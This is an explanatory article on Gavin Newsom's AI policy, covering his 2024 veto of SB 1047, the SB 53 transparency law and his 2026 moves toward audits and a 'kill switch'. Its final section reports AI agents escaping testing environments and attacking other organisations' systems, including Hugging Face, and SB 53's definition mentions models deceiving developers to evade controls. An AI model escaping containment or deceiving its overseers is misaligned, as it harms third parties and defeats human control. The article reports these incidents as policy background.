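# Gavin Newsom on AI: the SB 1047 veto, the SB 53 transparency law and what followed

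## What was SB 1047, and why did Newsom veto it?

Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, became governor of California in January 2019, and his second and last term ends in January 2027. He had previously been mayor of San Francisco and then lieutenant governor. When the Legislature passes a bill, the governor can sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. These powers give California's governor unusual weight in AI policy. In 2024, Congress had passed no general law on the safety of AI companies' products, and by the count Newsom used that year, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in California.

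On 29 September 2024, Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes such as biological attacks. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53. In 2026, after several incidents with AI agents, he sought stronger powers.

### The 2023 executive order

Newsom took his first large step on AI a year before the veto, when he signed Executive Order N-12-23 on 6 September 2023. The order concerns generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. "We're neither frozen by the fears nor hypnotized by the upside," he said (*Newsom wants to shape AI's future. Can California lead the way?*, Los Angeles Times, 2023).

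The order bound state agencies and placed no duties on AI companies. The text on the State of California's *Executive order* page gave agencies 60 days to report on the uses and risks of the technology and until January 2024 to write rules for buying it. The order also addressed catastrophic risk, before SB 1047 had been introduced. Newsom told security units inside the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, to analyse how generative AI could threaten the energy supply, including threats that could cause mass casualties. They were to give him a classified briefing and, where they could, publicly recommend ways to keep such systems under human control.

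The California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order* page lists what followed the order: a report on benefits and risks in November 2023, purchasing guidelines in March 2024 and a workforce report in July 2024. State officials warned in the 2023 report that generative AI can produce convincing but wrong answers and automate bias, according to The Press Democrat's *If California government wants to use AI*.

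### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill went through ten amended versions (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). In August, after advice from industry, Wiener dropped a proposed state Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury (Bustamante, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, 2024). The provisions below come from the final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

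The bill applied to "covered models", defined until 2027 as those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations that cost more than $100 million at market prices. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed the computing threshold.

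A legal trigger of this kind is called a compute threshold. It is practical because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. But the figure measures the computation used to train a model, which only roughly tracks what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers get the same ability from fewer operations.

A model could also be covered through fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model by training it on more data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency, which manages much of the state's administration, would have reset both compute thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which were set in the bill and would have risen with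 inflation.

The bill aimed at "critical harm", its term for what other bills call catastrophic risk. The definition covered harm that a model caused or materially enabled, in four classes:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a person did it
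- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request. The shutdown requirement applied only to training runs and copies under the developer's control, so it did not cover copies that others had downloaded.

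The bill required developers to test a model before releasing it and to keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the bill barred the developer from releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Starting in January 2026, an outside auditor would have had to check compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours.

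The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers for penalties and damages. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million, in addition to damages and court orders. The bill protected employees from retaliation for reporting dangers to the state, even when the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Employees could have sought a temporary or preliminary injunction against an employer that broke these rules. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), with five members appointed by the governor, would have approved the agency's regulations.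 The bill also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, which returned in SB 53.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. The Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to its official record, the *Assembly Daily Journal* (California State Assembly, 2024), though press counts differ. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. The Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed to override a veto.

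### Who wanted what from Newsom

The bill's passage set off an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Meta held events in San Francisco to rally startups against it, the San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported. Several Democratic members of Congress, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, whose district was in San Francisco, also opposed the bill, which came from their own party.

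Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, as did Hollywood figures, the National Organization for Women, youth groups and doctors.

Much of the dispute was about open source, the practice of publishing a model so that anyone can download and change it. Startups told the Chronicle that they would stop building, or leave the state, if they could face civil liability for what others did with their software. Wiener answered that the attorney general would pursue only catastrophic harms, such as those above $500 million in damage. The final text was broader. It used the $500 million figure to define critical harm, but it let the attorney general sue over any violation and seek the large penalties where someone had suffered bodily harm. A developer's duty of care also extended to some copies of its model outside its control. The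 startups' fear was exaggerated for firms that would never spend $100 million on a training run, but it had a basis in the text for Meta, which gives away large models.

Newsom showed his leanings on 17 September at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, where he appeared on stage with the company's chief executive, Marc Benioff. Benioff is godfather to Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quoted Newsom as saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He wanted rules that allow "risk-taking, but not recklessness", Fortune (2024) reported, and he worried about a chilling effect, above all on open source. He also spoke of a duty to address the more extreme concerns about AI, which he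 said many people shared, including its strongest promoters.

### The veto message, reason by reason

Twelve days later, Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill in a letter to the Senate. He mainly made three objections to the bill's design. He gave half a sentence to the harm to innovation and did not mention open source.

Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered only the largest models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The central question, he wrote, was whether to regulate by the cost and computing power used to train a model or by its "actual risks".

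The premise is sound, since a small model built for biology could be more useful to a weapon-maker than a large chatbot. That is a reason to add duties for small models, but it is an argument against testing large ones only if passing the bill would have made the public relax so much that it ended up less safe. Newsom offered no evidence for that. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, read the passage as rejecting the bill for not going far enough, and did not believe that this was Newsom's real reason.

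Newsom also misdescribed the bill by treating size and risk as alternatives. Computing power determined who had to run tests, and what a developer could do next depended on the risk those tests found. Proof of risk could not have triggered the duties that applied before training, such as security against theft, because there is no model to examine at that stage.

Newsom's complaint would have been stronger if it had focused on the bill's cost threshold. The agency could lower the compute threshold as training became more efficient, and it was required to target models that pose significant risk. But it could not cover a model that cost less than $100 million to train from scratch. If models with dangerous abilities came to cost less than that, the state would have needed a new statute. A one-line amendment would have fixed this defect.

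Newsom's second objection was that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

The setting in which a model is used is a good test for some harms, but a poor one for the harms SB 1047 covered. A model that screens job applicants or reads medical scans deserves more scrutiny than one that suggests recipes because of where it is used. But someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask a general chatbot at home, where there is no high-risk setting for a regulator to spot, and a developer who publishes a model for download does not know where it will be used. The bill also put no duties on a shop that used a covered model to answer customers, since it regulated developers and the operators of large computing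 clusters. Newsom did have a point about large models built for narrow purposes. A weather model above both thresholds would have needed the same protocol and yearly audit as a general-purpose one, however remote its connection to any critical harm.

Third, Newsom wanted rules based on evidence. He refused to settle for a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of what AI can do and how fast that is changing. He pointed to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was then writing guidance on national security risks.

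Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", saying that leading AI researchers had helped write it. Their involvement shows expert support, which is not quite the same as data. In 2024 no AI model had caused harm on the scale the bill addressed. The case for acting was largely a forecast, and Newsom could reasonably ask for a more careful one.

Newsom may not have needed a veto to get it. SB 1047 required developers to consider the same federal institute's guidance, and the state's audit rules had to be at least consistent with that guidance. The bill also required a yearly review of its thresholds in light of the scientific literature. Audits and the main penalties would not have begun until January 2026, and the first regulations were due a year later, so experts could have carried out a study while the law was being phased in.

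Newsom also conceded much to the bill's supporters in his veto letter. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he called for safety protocols and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. Many opponents thought that Congress, not a state, should deal with such risks, but Newsom wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially while Congress did nothing. He raised no specific objection to the audits, the whistleblower rules or the shutdown capability. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that he revived the idea of a shutdown capability in September 2026.

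### The reactions, and the case for the veto

Taken together, Newsom's first two objections were that the bill covered harmless uses of large models and missed dangerous small ones. Both criticisms can be true, though Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

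Wiener also said he would have welcomed these comments while there was still time to change the bill, and that complaint is harder to answer. He told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with Wiener's office as the bill moved through both houses, although Newsom had personally met some of the bill's most vocal opponents. Lawmakers rewrote the text repeatedly over those months, partly to meet industry's objections, so Newsom had many chances to ask for a lower cost floor or an exemption for narrow models if he wanted either.

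The bill's three sponsors criticized the veto. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "enduring power and influence" of a rich industry. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety, and Sunny Gandhi of the youth group Encode Justice promised to keep campaigning. Jennifer Barrera, president of the California Chamber of Commerce, thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's place as the industry's hub.

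Industry pressure probably contributed to the veto. Newsom repeated the opponents' main worry at Dreamforce, then based his veto letter on other grounds. That does not prove lobbying was decisive, and Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED another explanation. He said few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the industry, and with so many companies calling it dangerous, a veto may have looked safer.

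That is close to the best defence of the veto, which is stronger than the one in Newsom's letter. SB 1047 would have made developers legally liable for failing to take "reasonable care" in a field with few settled standards of care and hardly any experienced auditors. Developers would have kept part of that liability after their models left their control, and nobody knew how many companies would respond by keeping their models closed. If the law turned out badly, the Legislature would have had to repair it while those same companies lobbied over every clause. A veto meant losing one legislative session, provided that a better bill came next.

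That proviso is the weak point, along with the risk of waiting while the technology advanced. Wiener replied that companies building extremely powerful systems now faced no binding restrictions from any American policymaker. On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) listed 17 AI bills that Newsom had signed within a month, several of them on deepfakes. One of them, SB 896, required the Office of Emergency Services to extend its threat analysis from energy to water and then to communications. None required developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risk. On that subject, Newsom asked a group of academics for the analysis he had found missing, and he promised to work with the Legislature in its next session.

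## What did Newsom's expert group recommend, and what does SB 53 require?

The academics Newsom turned to on the day of the veto became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Senator Scott Wiener's office later said that Newsom wanted the group to provide workable guardrails and an analysis of where frontier models were heading.

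The group released a draft on 18 March 2025, collected more than 60 sets of comments and finished the report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents its conclusions as eight principles and takes no position on any bill.

### How much evidence is enough

The group relied on an international review by 96 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, for its account of the state of AI, and did not produce a new forecast of AI progress. The experts disagreed on whether AI would advance slowly or extremely fast. The group also noted that OpenAI's o3 model had recently outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test in their field, and that Anthropic had recently put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule out that the model needed them.

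Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly for lack of empirical evidence. Bommasani and colleagues answered that evidence includes modelling, adversarial testing and history, as well as harm that has already happened. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. On that view, a legislature can reasonably act on a forecast, which is roughly what Wiener tried to do in 2024.

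The group drew its historical examples mainly from three industries. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, and in 1988 a student's runaway program, the Morris worm, compromised 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained afterward because too much already depended on the design. Tobacco companies privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while paying to make the public doubt it. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company called such forecasts speculative.

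The group took its motto, "trust but verify", from these cases. It reasoned that developers know their models best, so the state should have them disclose what they know, and someone independent should check it.

Some commenters objected that AI companies, unlike cigarette makers, already publish safety reports. The group replied that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. Another weakness in the method is that the group also described pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as successes, but gave no example of a safety law that came too early or did more harm than good. The cases show why secrecy is dangerous, but readers can't tell from them how often precaution is a mistake.

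### The group's advice

The group wanted developers to tell the public more about where their training data comes from, how they handle risk, how they protect their models from theft, how they test before release, and how people use the models afterwards. It cited a 2024 index in which 14 developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about reducing risks and 15 percent for openness about the effects of their models.

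Disclosure alone would not be enough, because a company can only disclose what it has found. Outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than any company's staff and have no product to sell, but many companies can use their terms of service to ban researchers who probe for flaws. The group therefore favoured a "safe harbour", a legal shield for good-faith safety research like the one that protects people who test computer security.

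Newsom's expert group suggested that whistleblower protection might cover contractors, as well as reports of dangerous but legal actions, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy. It proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. The group said the list of reportable events should start narrow, so that officials don't miss serious reports among trivial ones, and that officials should revise the list as they learn more.

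The group distinguished four things a legal threshold could measure: the size of the company, the cost of building the model, what the model can do, and how widely people use it. It advised against generic measures of company size, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. It also advised against relying on training compute alone, because compute thresholds quickly become outdated and are a poor guide to how people will use a model. The group suggested that compute might work best as an inexpensive first filter to find developers who deserve closer scrutiny. Whatever measure a legislature chose, officials would need a way to change both the measure and the cutoff.

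Bommasani and colleagues left out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental cost of data centres and many kinds of misuse. They treated lawsuits mainly as something good disclosure would help companies avoid, and did not settle who should pay if a model caused a disaster. They made no recommendation on shutdown capability.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. Its early version was largely a whistleblower bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and it also revived CalCompute. He added the transparency rules in July, after the group's final report. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), is milder than that summer's drafts.

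A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or begins to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* counted five companies above both thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

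SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it guards unreleased models. The law does not set a level of safety that the company must reach, and a company may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies made such promises voluntarily in earlier years, but they can now be fined for breaking them.

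Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. Smaller developers need only include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 lacks the provision in SB 1047 that would have let the attorney general see the full safety plan on request.

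**Catastrophic risk.** The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
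- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition therefore seems to exclude attacks that a human hacker directs with a model's help, however much damage they do. SB 1047 would have covered such attacks on critical infrastructure.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model, injury or death after a developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially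 raises catastrophic risk. The public can also report incidents. The office keeps individual reports confidential and must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027.

**Internal use.** Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A company may use its most capable model for months before the public hears of it, and it only has to publish a transparency report when it releases the model.

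**Whistleblowers.** The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway.

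The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as "large". The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one that skips its transparency report faces no fine under it. The fine is for breaches such as hiding an incident, and the law has no separate penalty for causing one. San Francisco Public Press calculated a fine of $20,000 a life by dividing the $1 million by 50 victims, but the fine isn't for the deaths. Victims can still sue under existing law, and Transformer suggested that published frameworks could help them show a court what reasonable care looks like in the industry.

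SB 53 requires a 14-member consortium inside the Government Operations Agency to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, preferably housed at the University of California. The consortium's framework is due to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only once the Legislature funds it. The agency's entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, lists the deadline but no filed framework. Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, argued for the cluster by comparing Stanford's 300 specialised AI chips with Microsoft's 1.8 million.

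| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care; no release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
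| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| Largest penalties | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| Changing the compute threshold | Government Operations Agency | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned, subject to funding |

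### What survived from the group's report

SB 53 turned several of the group's ideas into law: published safety practices, a reporting system open to developers and the public, and some oversight of models that developers use internally.

Other recommendations made it into the law in weaker form. The July draft protected contractors who became whistleblowers, as the group had suggested, but the final law does not. The draft also let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, and the Legislature has to pass them. This fits poorly with the group's warning that thresholds quickly become outdated.

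On 5 September, lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. Until then, a company would have had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, if the theft could create a safety risk. Now it must report the theft only if someone is hurt. The group did advise starting with a narrow list, but reporting is supposed to warn the state in time to prepare, and this change delays the warning until someone has been injured. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another co-sponsor, told San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model could train its safeguards away.

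The largest cut to SB 53 was mandatory outside audits. The July draft required them from 2030, but lawmakers removed them in late August, according to Transformer. The group had not prescribed a yearly audit, and several commenters had warned it that the field had few evaluators and no agreed standards. But its motto did include independent verification. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to outside assessment but not to hire an assessor. It also omits the safe harbour for researchers. The state must therefore rely mostly on whistleblowers and the companies' own reports to learn that a company isn't following its framework.

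### The compute threshold returns

Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for singling out the largest models, but SB 53, which he signed, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. In a joint letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that the bill should regulate models according to their risk, not their developer's size. They quoted the working group's warning about DeepSeek. Lawmakers also added a revenue test that excused smaller companies from most of the duties, which widened the gap in coverage that Newsom had complained of in 2024.

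The best defence of Newsom is that the choice of threshold matters less when it triggers lighter obligations. Crossing SB 1047's threshold would have exposed a developer to audits, a possible ban on release and large penalties. Under SB 53, it mostly means publishing documents that leading companies already write, so including a harmless model places little burden on its developer. This is close to the group's idea of a threshold as a first filter. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's inflexible $100 million cost test, and the Legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller models may one day need their own rules.

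That addresses Newsom's complaint about strict standards for basic functions, but not his complaint about dangerous small models. SB 53 does not cover a small, specialised biology model, and SB 1047 would not have covered one either. Newsom had treated this gap as a reason to veto SB 1047, but he accepted it in 2025, probably because SB 53 was less burdensome.

### Negotiating with the governor's office

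In 2024 Wiener had complained that the governor's office would not engage with his office, but a year later the two sides negotiated the text of SB 53. At a hearing on 11 September 2025, Wiener described intensive work with "stakeholders including the administration", and Adam Billen of Encode, the third co-sponsor, credited the final amendments partly to negotiations with Newsom's staff (CalMatters, transcript of *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that technology companies, advocates and academics had joined the discussions, and that Anthropic had given technical help. Wiener's office would not tell the paper who had wanted which edits, so it is unclear whether Newsom's staff asked for the audits to be removed or only accepted their removal.

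Anthropic was the only leading developer to publicly back SB 53. It praised the bill for requiring disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical mandates", and warned that without a law, companies might cut back their safety programmes to compete. Anthropic also had an interest in the bill, which would bind its rivals to practices Anthropic already followed.

On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant with state law if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI (2025) argued publicly that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. The researcher Miles Brundage, who had reviewed the working group's draft, called this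 argument disingenuous because OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation.

Lehane got a small part of what he wanted. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's rule on incident reports if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. This exception applies only to incident reports, and it does not cover developers who follow the European code instead.

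Google took no public position. Meta set up a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to resist AI regulation in California. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, Leading the Future. The trade groups asked for a 60-day chance to fix mistakes and objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. Their opposition was quieter than in 2024, when 165 companies and organisations registered against SB 1047. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* listed the Service Employees International Union and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, among the supporters.

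The Assembly passed the final bill by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate passed it by 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly one year after the veto.

### The signing, the reception and New York

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom credited the working group with a "roadmap" and offered the law as a blueprint for other places while there was no national standard. If Congress adopted one at least as protective, he wanted the Legislature to align California's rules with it. He did not mention SB 1047 or explain why its compute threshold had become acceptable. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), Wiener thanked Newsom's administration for helping to refine the bill. The working group's three leaders said more cautiously that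 the law "moves us towards" their principles.

Supporters valued the law partly for the information it might produce. Woodside called it "evidence-generating policy", arguing that nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause and that disclosure would help legislators decide what the next law should address. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had opposed SB 1047, had thought SB 53 worth passing but doubted that disclosures about biological risk would calm a public more worried about AI's effects on jobs and teenagers.

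New York was the first test of Newsom's hope that SB 53 would be a blueprint. Legislators there had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, when SB 53 reached his desk. Their bill was tougher than SB 53. It required incident reports within 72 hours, even for incidents that had only raised the risk of serious harm, gave officials access to most redacted material, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The agreed version was weaker and followed much of SB 53's approach. It kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

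OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request came after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, an incident the law did not require OpenAI to report.

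## How has SB 53 worked, and why did Newsom seek stronger powers in 2026?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The frontier AI frameworks it requires are public, but the reports that companies send to the state are not. Companies submit them to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a secure portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office's first public totals are not due until 2027, so outsiders cannot tell how many incident reports, if any, it received in the law's first year.

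The frameworks are weak evidence of the law's effect, because the leading companies already had them. The fine for breaking a framework also gives a company a reason to promise less, since a vaguer framework is harder to break. If the framework commits the company to a particular test before every release, for example, the attorney general can catch it skipping the test.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out the law, said California still had to decide in November how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies to cover, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive (Ziosi, 2026). The study called SB 53 a "critical first step" but said the state needed stronger outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Its 13 writers included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led Newsom's expert group, so the criticism came from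 people who wanted the law to succeed.

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI because AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place. The article does not name the law behind the claims. SB 53 would be a narrow basis for them because it penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but not for having weak safeguards unless the company had promised stronger ones.

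### What moved Newsom

The Hugging Face attack was one of several. Kuang reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had left their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' systems. In early September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans", and former colleagues quickly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea. President Trump called the slowdown campaign a "conspiracy".

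The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) opens with two dangers as background to Newsom's response: people who apparently tried to make bioweapons with AI products, and agents that worked alone or together to defeat their developers' security. The summer's incidents are direct evidence of the second danger, because they showed that agents could get past containment and attack real targets without anyone telling them to. They are much weaker evidence about bioweapons, where the danger depends on what a person can do with a model's help.

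The best argument that Newsom has been consistent is that he asked for empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and by September 2026 he had some. The argument against him is that the bill's shutdown requirement and yearly audits would have been in force by that summer. Nobody can show that they would have prevented the escapes, since a shutdown capability helps only once someone notices that an agent has escaped. But the audits would have given the state outside checks on these companies' safety procedures, which it lacked.

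The AI industry's position had also changed. In 2024 it mostly opposed new duties, but by 2026 OpenAI was asking California for a tougher law and the head of Anthropic wanted the whole field to slow down, which made it much easier politically for Newsom to act.

### The September order

Newsom signed the order on 18 September. It did not itself require a shutoff, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* pointed out. It directed the Government Operations Agency to work with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts on changes to state law, and Kuang reported a deadline of 16 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) lists four changes for them to consider:

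- placing an independent verification organisation inside each frontier company's laboratory to carry out regular audits
- having such an organisation verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing outside checks that it works
- adding loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack to the definition of a critical safety incident

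The order also sped up two laws that Newsom had signed earlier that month. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which have the technical skill to examine AI models for safety risks and recommend fixes. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Both laws deal with who is qualified to check AI systems, and the order asked the experts how to make companies undergo those checks.

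Newsom named four advisers on 23 September in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026). Jason Goldman, who led product teams early on at Google and Twitter, was the White House's first chief digital officer. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, studies AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI. Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, was acting head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of new technology, had advised the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the federal body whose work Newsom cited in his veto letter.

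The four are mainly experts in governance, and the governor's office said they would consult technical researchers. They had less than eight weeks, while Newsom's previous expert group had taken almost nine months.

### What the November report recommends

The agency released its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Newsom's office summarised it in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The longest press account is *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story that Lost Coast Outpost republished.

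The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, drawing on national and international ones. This would be the biggest change from SB 53, which lets each company write its own framework and requires the company to follow it.

Independent organisations would test models and verify safety claims throughout training, development and deployment. The state would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise.

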